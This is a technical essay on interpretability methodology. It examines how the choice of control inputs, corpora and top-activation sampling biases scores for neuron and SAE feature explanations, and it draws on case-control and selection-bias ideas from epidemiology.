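For a neuron, unrelated and least-activating inputs are the closest equivalent of using healthy volunteers to evaluate a diagnostic test. Random passages differ slightly because they represent the inactive part of the corpus, so using them is more like evaluating the test by screening the general public. The result is correct for the public but can be badly wrong for the clinic, which in the "stop" example is the set of passages that contain the word.

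### People choosing between images

Experiments on vision networks show how much an extreme contrast can make an explanation look better than it is. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The reference images, which served as the explanation, were either natural photographs or synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.

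People chose correctly 92% of the time with natural references, 82% with synthetic ones, and close to the chance rate of 50% with none. But one of the two new images came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. The team chose these extremes to estimate the best performance people could reach, and warned that results might differ with less extreme images.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the task on 767 units from nine networks. With extreme images and natural references, people were right about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, and kept the same references. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell close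 to chance with synthetic ones. People did not necessarily do well in the harder versions on units they had understood well in the easy one.

The milder images might activate a unit for a different reason than the references do, which would make the task unfair. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered smoothly. This makes a different reason less likely, though several concepts can still produce a single peak. The experiment also made the strongly and weakly activating images milder together, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the controls.

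An earlier experiment, in Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues' *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used two almost identical images. Both were copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square, such as a grey-brown one, over a different part. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

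Participants were right 66% to 67% of the time with references and 60% without any, so the references added about 7 percentage points, compared with roughly 40 in the experiment with extreme images. The gains aren't strictly comparable because the units and tasks differed, but most of the apparent understanding in the easier task, the one with extreme images, didn't carry over to this one. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies.

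### CoSy's control images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses random natural images as controls in an automated test of neuron explanations. A text-to-image model generates pictures from an explanation, and the test compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on the controls. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the controls are the ImageNet validation images. One of the test's two scores is AUC, the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control does.

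The team checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49. The control set included photographs of the neuron's own class, which should activate it, so the team repeated the test without them. The average AUC for correct labels was unchanged to two decimal places, and random labels had 0.49 to 0.52.

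AUC could hardly have changed, because with equal numbers of images per class, the target class makes up only 0.1% of the controls. Removing it can move AUC by at most about 0.001. The other score, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the control activations, is more sensitive. A few photographs with very high activations inflate that standard deviation and lower the score. The last column below gives the predicted effect, assuming that real photographs of the class activate the neuron as strongly as generated ones.

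| Network | Score without target class | Score with target class | Predicted score with target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6.59 | 6.46 | 6.45 |
| DenseNet161 | 7.33 | 7.11 | 7.14 |
| GoogLeNet | 8.01 | 7.74 | 7.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14.7 | 13.12 | 13.32 |

The check shows that a few mislabelled controls do little harm, and near misses have little influence for the same reason. For example, a neuron for pugs might be given the explanation "dog". About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds. If dogs of any breed activate the neuron more than everything else does, the generated dog images will activate it more than the 88% of controls that aren't dogs and about half of the 12% that are. The AUC is then 0.88 + 0.06 = 0.94. For comparison, INVERT, one of the best explanation methods in CoSy's benchmark of hidden neurons, averaged 0.93 on ResNet18 and 0.96 on ResNet50.

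The benchmark did detect much worse explanations from another method, MILAN, whose average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 across six networks. Its explanations included "white areas" and "nothing", which Kopf and colleagues note are difficult for a text-to-image model to draw. This probably accounts for part of the low scores.

### When random controls are enough

Random controls give an unbiased estimate of specificity for the corpus they come from, which researchers can combine with the unit's activation frequency to estimate precision. Choosing them requires no search and no judgment about what counts as similar. They don't depend on the explanation, so researchers can use the same set for every explanation of a unit. Another team can reproduce the set from the corpus and a random seed.

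Random controls are enough to reject bad explanations, since an explanation that fails such an easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one. They also suit claims about large amounts of ordinary text. Someone who plans to filter a large corpus with an explanation needs to know what share of random passages it wrongly fits. The sample must be large enough to support the claim. If none of n random controls produces a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 3/n, or 14% for 20 controls (by the exact formula) and 0.05% for 6,000.

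Small random samples can also work when near misses are common. If 10% of passages were near misses, a sample of 20 random controls would include at least one 88% of the time. Near misses are more likely to be this common for units that fire often and for very broad explanations. They are unlikely to be this common for the narrow features of a large SAE, where the choice is often between two explanations as similar as "stop" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".

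Detection scores may not be reproducible even when the controls are. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating examples from the same corpus, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. They count anything under 50% as poor. Only the activating examples changed between draws, so better controls alone wouldn't fix this.

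## Selection bias from the corpus and the top examples

Researchers choose a corpus to search, then a rule for picking case inputs from it, usually some version of "take the strongest activations". These two choices determine which activating inputs can appear in a test, and either can make a wrong explanation look right, even with good controls.

### What selection bias is

People often use "selection bias" for any sample that doesn't represent its population. *A structural approach to selection bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives a narrower causal definition. A study has selection bias if it conditions on (looks at only one value of) a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Epidemiologists call this common effect a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram.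 Inclusion in the sample is often a collider, and researchers condition on it when they analyse only the cases that were included.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes Berkson's bias, the textbook example of selection bias, in which risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively related among hospital patients. The same bias can affect conclusions about a neuron. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 passages contain legal terms, 1,000 activate the neuron, and 100 do both, which is what chance predicts if the two are unrelated. A researcher builds a test set by combining all the passages found in a keyword search for legal terms with all the activating passages. Of the 1,000 passages with legal terms, 10% activate the neuron. All of the 900 without legal terms activate it, because they were included only if they did. In this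 test set, legal terms and activation would therefore appear negatively related.

Conditioning on a collider can also change the strength of a real association, as *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* points out. The two-by-two table shows by how much. Suppose the researcher keeps a fraction f_A of the hits, f_B of the misses, f_C of the false alarms and f_D of the correct rejections. Then

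odds ratio in the sample = true odds ratio × (f_A f_D) / (f_B f_C)

In ordinary case-control sampling, selection depends only on activation, so f_A = f_B and f_C = f_D, and the factor is 1. The factor can differ from 1 only if selection depends on both activation and the concept. Selection biases recall more easily than the odds ratio, because recall is wrong whenever f_A and f_B differ.

In the causal diagram for a neuron, the properties of a passage, such as its topic, style and wording, affect whether the concept is present and how strongly the neuron activates. They also affect whether the passage is included in the corpus, since an encyclopedia covers only some topics and styles. Inclusion is therefore a common effect of causes of the concept and causes of the activation.

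Picking the strongest activations makes selection depend on activation strength as well. If passages with the concept activate the unit more strongly than other activating passages do, they are more likely to be chosen as case inputs.

The corpus biases a conclusion only when the claim extends beyond that corpus. "On Wikipedia, this unit fires on song titles" can be true, but dropping "on Wikipedia" turns it into a claim about text in general, which examples from Wikipedia alone can't support.

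### The BERT illusion

The best-known warning about corpora concerns BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one of its neurons, number 221, in three datasets. The top sentences in each dataset shared an obvious pattern, but the pattern was different each time. Someone with only one of the datasets would have found a clear explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

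Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. In an annotation study of 25 neurons, people found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The illusion also appeared for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. This is probably the most damaging result in the paper, because nobody would expect a random direction to represent anything in particular. If its top sentences also look coherent, coherent top sentences are weak evidence that a neuron encodes a concept.

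Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the misleading themes in top examples to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and the narrowness of common text corpora. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and an activation measures how far the point lies in one direction. The top examples are the sentences in the corpus that lie farthest in that direction. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together, so the top examples often share a theme. Another corpus occupies a different part of the space, so its top examples may share a different theme.

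A simplified example shows why better controls from the same corpus don't help. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 if a sentence names a song, 4 if it contains a year, and 0 otherwise. In a history corpus that never mentions songs, "contains a year" predicts activation perfectly, so it would get a balanced accuracy of 1 against any controls from that corpus, including near misses such as sentences with other numbers. These controls satisfy the study base principle, but the corpus is missing active inputs, namely the sentences that name songs.

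Some directions did keep the same meaning across datasets, but Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a neuron on several datasets before interpreting it. They studied BERT's own neurons and combinations of them, so their results don't show whether the same problem affects the units SAEs produce, which are supposed to have fewer unrelated meanings.

### SAE features on four corpora

It doesn't seem to cure it completely. Van der Ben and colleagues had a language model explain the same SAE features separately on four corpora. For one feature of the model Apertus-8B, the explanations were roughly:

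- titles, headings and introductory sentences (the Pile, a mixed collection of text);
- the end of a phrase (C4, cleaned web text);
- passive constructions with "by" (Wikipedia);
- comments in assembly language (GitHub code).

Detection scores ranged only from 0.60 to 0.65, so the scores gave no hint that the explanations disagreed.

This was part of a larger experiment on how much the scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. The team took about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one choice at a time. Besides the corpus, they varied:

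- the draw, with five random sets of ten passages, each from a feature's 100 strongest;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

They used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept. Purity is high if the passages that express the concept have the highest activations.

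The next table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 when each feature keeps its score across conditions, and near 0 when a feature's score under one condition barely predicts its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
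| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores stay consistent when only the explanation's wording changes, so the scorer is mostly responding to its meaning. The scores become very inconsistent when the passages change. Fuzzing scores are unreliable in every row.

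The team also compared these choices with SAE architecture, which is what many papers use such scores to evaluate. For simulation on Pythia, their text attributes 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to the architecture, while their full table of results has 50% and 2%. The conclusion is the same with either pair. (In the table, the shares for the four choices and the architecture add up to about 100%, so they compare these sources with one another and leave out differences between features.)

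### How much of the instability is real

The figure for the draw probably overstates what random sampling does. Here are the average simulation scores in each of the five draws.

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, but these averages clearly differ. Chance can't explain the differences. Each Pythia average covers about 239 features and has a standard error of around 0.02, so independent draws should have given nearly equal averages. The two models' averages also follow almost the same sequence, although the models have different features. Something about each draw must have affected all features alike. The same random seed may have picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100. A shift common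 to all features would increase the draw's share of the variance and lower the intraclass correlation.

Detection doesn't have this problem, since its averages on Pythia stay between 0.61 and 0.63. Its weakness is that it tests each feature on only ten activating and ten random passages. One changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features within a draw (0.05 to 0.06). A test with 100 passages of each kind, as Paulo and colleagues used, would almost certainly be more reliable. The low coefficients therefore reflect the unreliability of small tests, but they don't show that features lack stable scores.

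Simulation scores may also be noisy because they are based on few data points. The paper defines simulation over tokens, but the published prompt specifies one number per passage. With ten passages, the standard error of a correlation is 0.33 when the true correlation is 0. This could explain why the simulation scores for one Pythia feature ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five nearly identical explanations, all about algebraic equations.

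Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that scores well on code and badly on Wikipedia may just be a feature for code. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub. Its simulation scores were 0.69 or higher on all four, and the team suggests that it tracks a broad concept of infection. Here the explanations differ because each corpus contains only part of what the feature responds to.

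The team argues that this can't be the full explanation, because scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. They write that the overlap between the top ten features on these two corpora, ranked by simulation score, was 0.68 times what chance predicts in both models. In their table, however, 0.68 is the Pythia average over all pairs of corpora, the Apertus average is 0.97, and both confidence intervals include 1. With 190 features, two random lists of ten would share about half a feature on average (10 × 10 / 190), so a below-chance overlap means very little here, and "no better than chance" is a fair summary for simulation. For detection, the overlap was 4 times chance in Pythia and 9 times in Apertus, or roughly two and four shared features out of ten.

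Each corpus sample also had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so even two samples of the Pile might produce quite different top passages. Comparing two such samples would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise. To find out whether a real difference remains, researchers could score the explanation from each corpus on the others. If "passive constructions" scores poorly on C4, it describes at most the feature's behaviour on Wikipedia.

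The corpus also determines which features get a score at all. Of the Pythia features, 258 fired at least once on the Pile sample, 215 on Wikipedia, and 190 on all four corpora. Paulo and colleagues saw the same effect in an SAE with 131,000 features. On a 10-million-token sample of the web corpus RedPajama, 15% of the features never fired, compared with 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. An average score therefore covers only the features that the corpus activates. Paulo and colleagues found no significant effect of the dataset on average scores, but an average can stay the same while the scores of individual features change.

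Van der Ben and colleagues end with a minimum reporting checklist:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the name and version of the explainer model;
- at least one measure of stability, either the intraclass correlation or the overlap between top features.

They suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice chance. The checklist is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but it has no entry for control inputs, so two papers could have identical checklists and still use controls of very different difficulty.

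### What the strongest activations leave out

Even within a suitable corpus, a neuron's strongest activations may be a poor guide to the rest. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation, added up the absolute changes from the top down, and averaged the results across neurons.

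| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The explanation method MILAN uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Images with strong activations each matter more, and the top 100 have about 7.6 times the average effect, but there are very few of them. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

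This matters because weaker activations sometimes have a different cause from strong ones. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. Methods that used only the top images didn't reveal the response to dogs.

These numbers don't carry over directly to SAE features. If a feature is zero on 99.9% of inputs, setting it to zero changes nothing on those inputs, so all of its effect lies in the remaining 0.1%. How that effect divides between strong and weak activations remains unknown. The measure also includes every small change in loss, even when the network's answer stays the same, which gives more weight to the many images with weak activations.

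Paulo and colleagues compared explanations of SAE features written from the strongest examples with those written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. They scored both on activating passages from every tenth of the range. Explanations from top examples were more concise and better at rejecting non-activating passages, but they missed more of the weak activations and had lower average scores. Examples from the whole range sometimes produced explanations too broad to be useful. The controls were random passages, which rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad, so the test may have favoured the broader explanations.

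The team notes that broad sampling would lose its advantage if the scoring used only top examples. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 passages and the explanation fits 600 of them, including 90 of the 100 strongest. True recall is 0.6, but a test on the 100 strongest gives 0.9. In the formula for selection bias, f_A is the share of fitting passages that are among the 100 strongest (90/600 = 0.15), and f_B is the same share for the passages that don't fit (10/400 = 0.025). With random controls, the odds ratio is therefore six times too high. Top-and-random sampling for simulation has a similar bias.

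A researcher may reasonably argue that weak activations are mostly noise and that only strong ones matter. The claim should then be limited to activations above a stated threshold, and the controls must include some passages that activate the neuron weakly. Without them, the test can't show whether the explanation separates strong activations from weak ones, which is now part of the claim.

### Choosing units and scoring them on the same inputs

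Researchers often score many units, pick the best and report the same scores they used to pick them. Neuroscientists call this double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) defines it as using the same data for selection and for analyzing what was selected.

A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how selection bias can create a false difference. The simulated brain region responds equally to conditions A and B. Researchers outline the region by selecting places where the response to A exceeds the response to a third condition, D. This favors places where noise happened to raise the response to A, so within the outlined region A also seems to exceed B, with p < 0.01. The false difference disappears if researchers use separate data to outline the region.

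The effect can be large when each unit is tested on few passages. Suppose 1,000 units all have worthless explanations, and each is tested on ten activating and ten non-activating passages. The scorer is guessing, so the true balanced accuracy is 0.5 for every unit. About 21 units will score 0.75 or more by chance, and the best will usually reach 0.85. With 100 passages of each kind, the best would score only about 0.61.

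The intraclass correlation (ICC) gives a rough way to correct for this. If the average score is m, a unit that scored x has an expected score of about m + ICC × (x − m) on a new draw. For detection on Pythia, m is 0.62 and the ICC for new draws is 0.18, so a feature picked for its score of 0.75 has an expected score of about 0.64 on the next draw.

Reuse can also happen one step earlier, when the explainer and the scorer see the same passages, so an overfitted explanation still scores well. Van der Ben and colleagues say they scored explanations on held-out passages, but their appendix lists the ten strongest passages as both the source of explanations and the activating items for detection. The same circularity arises when researchers choose features for how well they separate two sets of prompts, then cite that separation as evidence of what the features encode.

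Using data twice isn't always a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket rules against it, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues limit their warning to results that aren't independent of the selection criterion. The average score of all 1,000 units above is still about 0.5, because it involves no selection. Testing thousands of units against the same random controls is also fine, as long as researchers don't then select the highest-scoring units and report their original scores.

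Scoring the top-scoring units again on new inputs removes the luck that got them chosen, and it takes little work because only a few units are left. But it doesn't remove a bias that the old and new inputs share. If both sets contain only the Wikipedia passages that activate a unit most strongly, an explanation that holds only for those kinds of passages will pass again.

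## Matched controls

Two explanations of the same unit usually make the same prediction for nearly every passage in a corpus. Neither "common idioms" nor "cheerful text" fits a tax form, so a tax form provides no evidence for choosing between them. Matched controls share a stated property with the case inputs. This is meant to hold a rival explanation constant, so that only the claimed concept differs between the two groups. If the case inputs are cheerful idioms, the matched controls are cheerful passages without idioms. "Cheerful text" then fits both groups equally well and gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, while "common idioms" still separates them.

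### What a matched score measures

Every detection score measures how well an explanation accounts for the unit being active on inputs A rather than on inputs B. Changing B therefore changes what the score measures, yet papers usually describe A with some care and hardly describe B.

Take the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If B consists of random passages, we are asking why the feature fires on its activating passages rather than on ordinary text, and "because they contain the word 'stop'" is a good answer. If every passage in B also contains "stop", we are asking why the feature fires on some uses of the word rather than others, and that answer doesn't help because both sets of passages contain the word.

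Suppose half of the activating passages contain "don't stop" and half contain "won't stop", and another 2% of the corpus contains "don't" or "won't" but not "stop". The table gives the balanced accuracy of four explanations for a scorer that makes no mistakes. The controls in the third column contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't", and those in the last column contain "don't" or "won't" without "stop".

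| Explanation | Random controls | Controls with "stop" | Controls with "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | nearly 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "don't" or "won't" | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all the controls contain "stop", the score for the explanation "the word 'stop'" falls from nearly 1 to 0.5, because the explanation fits every case and every control. This broad explanation scores well above the narrower "'stop' after 'don't'" with random controls, but below it with these matched controls.

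But matched controls can't test the property they are matched on. When every input contains "stop", the explanation "'don't' or 'won't'" gets a perfect score, even though the feature never fires on "don't go". Similarly, an epidemiological study that matches on age can't measure the effect of age without outside data. A claim with two parts therefore needs two sets of controls, each holding one part constant and varying the other, and only the correct explanation scores 1 in every column.

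### Finding the matches

A keyword search can find passages containing "stop", but only if the researcher already suspects that the word matters. Other methods find near misses even when the researcher has no particular word in mind.

One way to choose matched controls uses the SAE itself. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active (in the formula x̂ = Mᵀc, feature i's direction is row i of M). The researcher finds the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the target feature's direction. The controls are passages on which one of these neighbours fires and the target doesn't.

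EleutherAI tried this in 2024 because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. A good explanation should distinguish a feature from these close neighbours, but neighbours often fire on the same passages. EleutherAI had not fully accounted for this overlap and moved the results to an appendix.

Another method uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that similar passages are close together. The researcher pairs each activating passage with the nearest one that leaves the unit inactive. EleutherAI also suggested embedding the explanation and searching for passages near it. This would find passages that seem to fit the explanation, but each new explanation would need its own controls. Embeddings also tend to reflect topic more than exact wording, so the nearest neighbours of "don't stop the music" might all be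 about music without containing the word "stop".

He and colleagues tested explanations with human annotators. Each annotator saw an explanation and two semantically similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one with zero activation, and chose the one more likely to activate the feature. This is harder than choosing between a strongly activating text and a random one, though it leaves out weak activations. The researchers hid which method had produced the explanation and shuffled the order of the texts. Explanations from their own method, SAEExplainer, helped annotators most.

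A minimal pair gives the closest match, since the two inputs differ in only one word. For example, the researcher changes "don't stop" to "must stop", runs the model again and checks whether the activation disappears. EleutherAI proposed two edits for testing explanations. Replacing the activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature tests whether an explanation is precise enough about the words involved, and having a language model rewrite the surrounding text tests whether the explanation depends too much on context.

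The idea is older than SAEs. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) tested features of a sentiment classifier by swapping a word associated with positive activation of a feature for one associated with negative activation. The swap reversed the predicted sentiment 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the words mattered to the classifier, but it doesn't show that a description of the feature was precise.

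Minimal pairs can also serve as controls when researchers change a model's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In a sentence beginning "The key near the cabinet", changing "key" to "keys" should switch the model's next word from "is" to "are", but changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should not. They copied a few feature activations from each edited sentence into the original. A test counted as a success only if the activations from the first edit switched the verb and those from the second did not. Without the second edit, features that respond to any plural noun could have passed.

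### Scores against random and close controls

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic explanations are too broad and ignore features with several meanings. They select inactive sentences by similarity and find that these "close negatives" refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also propose explanations made of separate components, which an explainer refines step by step through a tree of candidates, and report that both changes improve quality. The close-negative result fits the "stop" arithmetic, in which a broad explanation passes with random controls but fails with matched ones.

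In an experiment with a different main purpose, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations in the middle layers of the language models they studied. A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small group of features to reconstruct that direction, and in many models those features dominate the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan's alternative, called bypass, removes the direction before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards.

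To see whether bypass makes features easier to explain, they took eight models and scored 200 features from each SAE: the 100 whose removal did the most damage and 100 random ones. A language model wrote each explanation from activating examples. A second model then judged up to 50 other activating examples and two sets of controls:

- 50 random examples on which the feature was inactive;
- up to 50 inactive examples on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fired.

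Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, took turns as explainer and judge. The table averages the AUC over the eight models, where 0.5 is chance.

| Features | Qwen explains, random controls | Qwen explains, close controls | Mistral explains, random controls | Mistral explains, close controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100, standard SAE | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Random 100, bypass SAE | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
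| Top 100, standard SAE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Top 100, bypass SAE | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

These averages cover 64 comparisons, and the score was lower with close controls in 63 of them. The activating examples and explanations stayed the same, so the drop comes from the controls. For a typical feature, close controls removed roughly a third of the apparent skill above chance.

The exception was the top features of the standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose AUC rose from 0.586 to 0.625 when Mistral wrote the explanations. These features may have similar decoder directions because they all help reconstruct the dominant direction, not because they fire on similar text. Similarity between directions is only a proxy for similarity between inputs, so a researcher should check that the supposedly hard controls are harder.

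Close controls also changed some comparisons between the two SAEs. In their main text, Delisle and Tan use random controls and report that bypass raised the top features' scores in five models (GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B). With close controls, the average gain in those models fell from 0.20 to 0.14 when Qwen wrote the explanations. When Mistral wrote them, most of the gain disappeared, falling from 0.08 to 0.02.

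Across eight models and both explainers, the better-scoring SAE changed in three of 16 comparisons, and none of the reversed leads exceeded 0.02. The published 95% intervals, which cover only random controls, extend about 0.04 or 0.05 on either side of each difference, so these reversals could easily be noise. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the standard SAE's lead roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18 with Qwen as explainer and from 0.10 to 0.20 with Mistral.

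Comparing two SAEs this way is also a problem because each SAE's close controls come from its own neighbouring features. If one SAE's features have nearer neighbours, its test may be harder, and its lower score might then be a poor measure of its explanations. Random controls from the same corpus avoid most of this difference. To keep the advantage of close controls, researchers could use one embedding model to find similar passages and apply the same rule to both SAEs.

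### Matching does not remove confounding

A researcher who matches controls to cases on age in a case-control study also has to account for age in the analysis, because matching alone doesn't remove confounding by age.

Pearce (2016) shows why in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, using an invented population of 200,000 healthy people and 390 cases. The exposure doubles the odds of disease among both the young and the old. But most cases are old, and old people are less often exposed, so the odds ratio for the whole population is 0.86 and the exposure looks slightly protective. Pearce then gives each case a control from the same age group.

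| Age group | Exposed cases | Unexposed cases | Exposed controls | Unexposed controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 10 | 72 | 18 | 2.00 |
| Old | 100 | 200 | 60 | 240 | 2.00 |
| Combined | 180 | 210 | 132 | 258 | 1.68 |

Matching moves the combined odds ratio from 0.86 to 1.68, but the correct value of 2.00 appears only within the age groups.

Matching makes the controls resemble the cases in exposure as well as in age. *Thrombosis after Travel* describes a study of blood clots in which the controls were the patients' partners. Couples tend to travel together, so a simple comparison would have understated the risk of travel, and the researchers corrected for this in their analysis. Similarly, a passage's nearest neighbours in embedding space often share the explanation's concept as well as the passage's topic.

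Matching makes inclusion in the sample depend on both the disease and the matched property, so inclusion is a collider, as in Berkson's bias. Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018), in *Case–control matching*, call the result an intentional selection bias, which adds to the original confounding until the analysis adjusts for both. Wan, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Does matching introduce confounding or selection bias into the matched case-control design?*, argue instead that exact pair matching cancels the original confounding completely but leaves a residual selection effect. They agree that an unadjusted analysis is biased.

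The bias usually pulls the odds ratio towards 1, and it disappears if the exposure has no effect. A matched test of a neuron may therefore understate a real association, but the matched property can't create one by itself. If an explanation separates cases from exactly matched controls more often than expected by chance, something other than that property must be responsible.

The size of the association still needs careful interpretation. Suppose a unit's explanation is "questions", and half of its activating passages come from web forums and half from an encyclopedia. Forums supply 10% of the inactive passages in the corpus. On forums, the explanation fits 90% of active passages and 60% of inactive ones. In the encyclopedia, it fits 40% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones. The odds ratio is 6 in both sources.

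| Analysis | Odds ratio | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random controls, sources combined | 10.5 | 0.75 |
| Controls matched on source, combined | 3.4 | 0.65 |
| Within each source | 6.0 | 0.65 |

Random controls overstate the association between questions and the unit's activation because forum passages are more likely both to contain questions and to activate the unit. Matched controls understate the association when the researcher combines the sources.

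With one matched control per case, the combined balanced accuracy is the average of the sources' scores, weighted by their numbers of cases. It therefore needs no correction when used to summarize how well the explanation works within a source. But specificity is 0.65 on the matched controls and 0.85 on the corpus, so calculating precision from the matched figure would give the wrong result.

Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) explain in *Causal Diagrams* that matching exposed people with unexposed people in a cohort study can prevent confounding by the matched variables. A minimal pair works like a cohort study, because the researcher edits the word first and records the activation afterwards. But if the researcher keeps only the edits that switch the unit off, selection depends on the outcome. The fair procedure is to choose the edits in advance and report all the results, including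 those where the unit stayed active.

### Reporting scores by stratum

The epidemiologists' remedy is stratification, which means dividing the inputs into groups (strata) by the matched property, calculating the result within each group, and then combining the results. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* found that matching on a confounder greatly reduced the bias, and that also adjusting for it removed almost all of the rest.

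The report on a neuron would list each stratum's size in the corpus, the number of controls drawn from it and the number of false alarms. Here is an example for the "stop" feature in a corpus of a million passages, 100 of which activate it. For simplicity, the example assumes that no inactive passage contains both "stop" and one of the two contractions.

| Inactive passages | Number in corpus | Controls drawn | False alarms, "stop" | False alarms, "don't" or "won't" |
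|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "stop" | 500 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| With "don't" or "won't" | 20,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| With none of these words | 979,400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The rows show what each explanation gets wrong, which a single score would hide. The researcher can also use the sizes to weight the controls and undo the matching. Each control in the first row stands for 25 passages, so the 20 false alarms for "stop" represent 500, which recovers the true precision of 17%. For "don't" or "won't", the estimate is 100 / 20,100, or 0.5%. The test uses 140 controls, whereas a random sample would need about 6,000 to be likely to include even one passage from the first row.

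Matching improves precision much less in Pearce's example, where it narrows the 95% confidence interval only from 1.38–2.89 to 1.42–2.81. His two age groups are the same size, so random controls already cover both. Near misses for a neuron can be a tiny fraction of the corpus, so random controls may include few of them.

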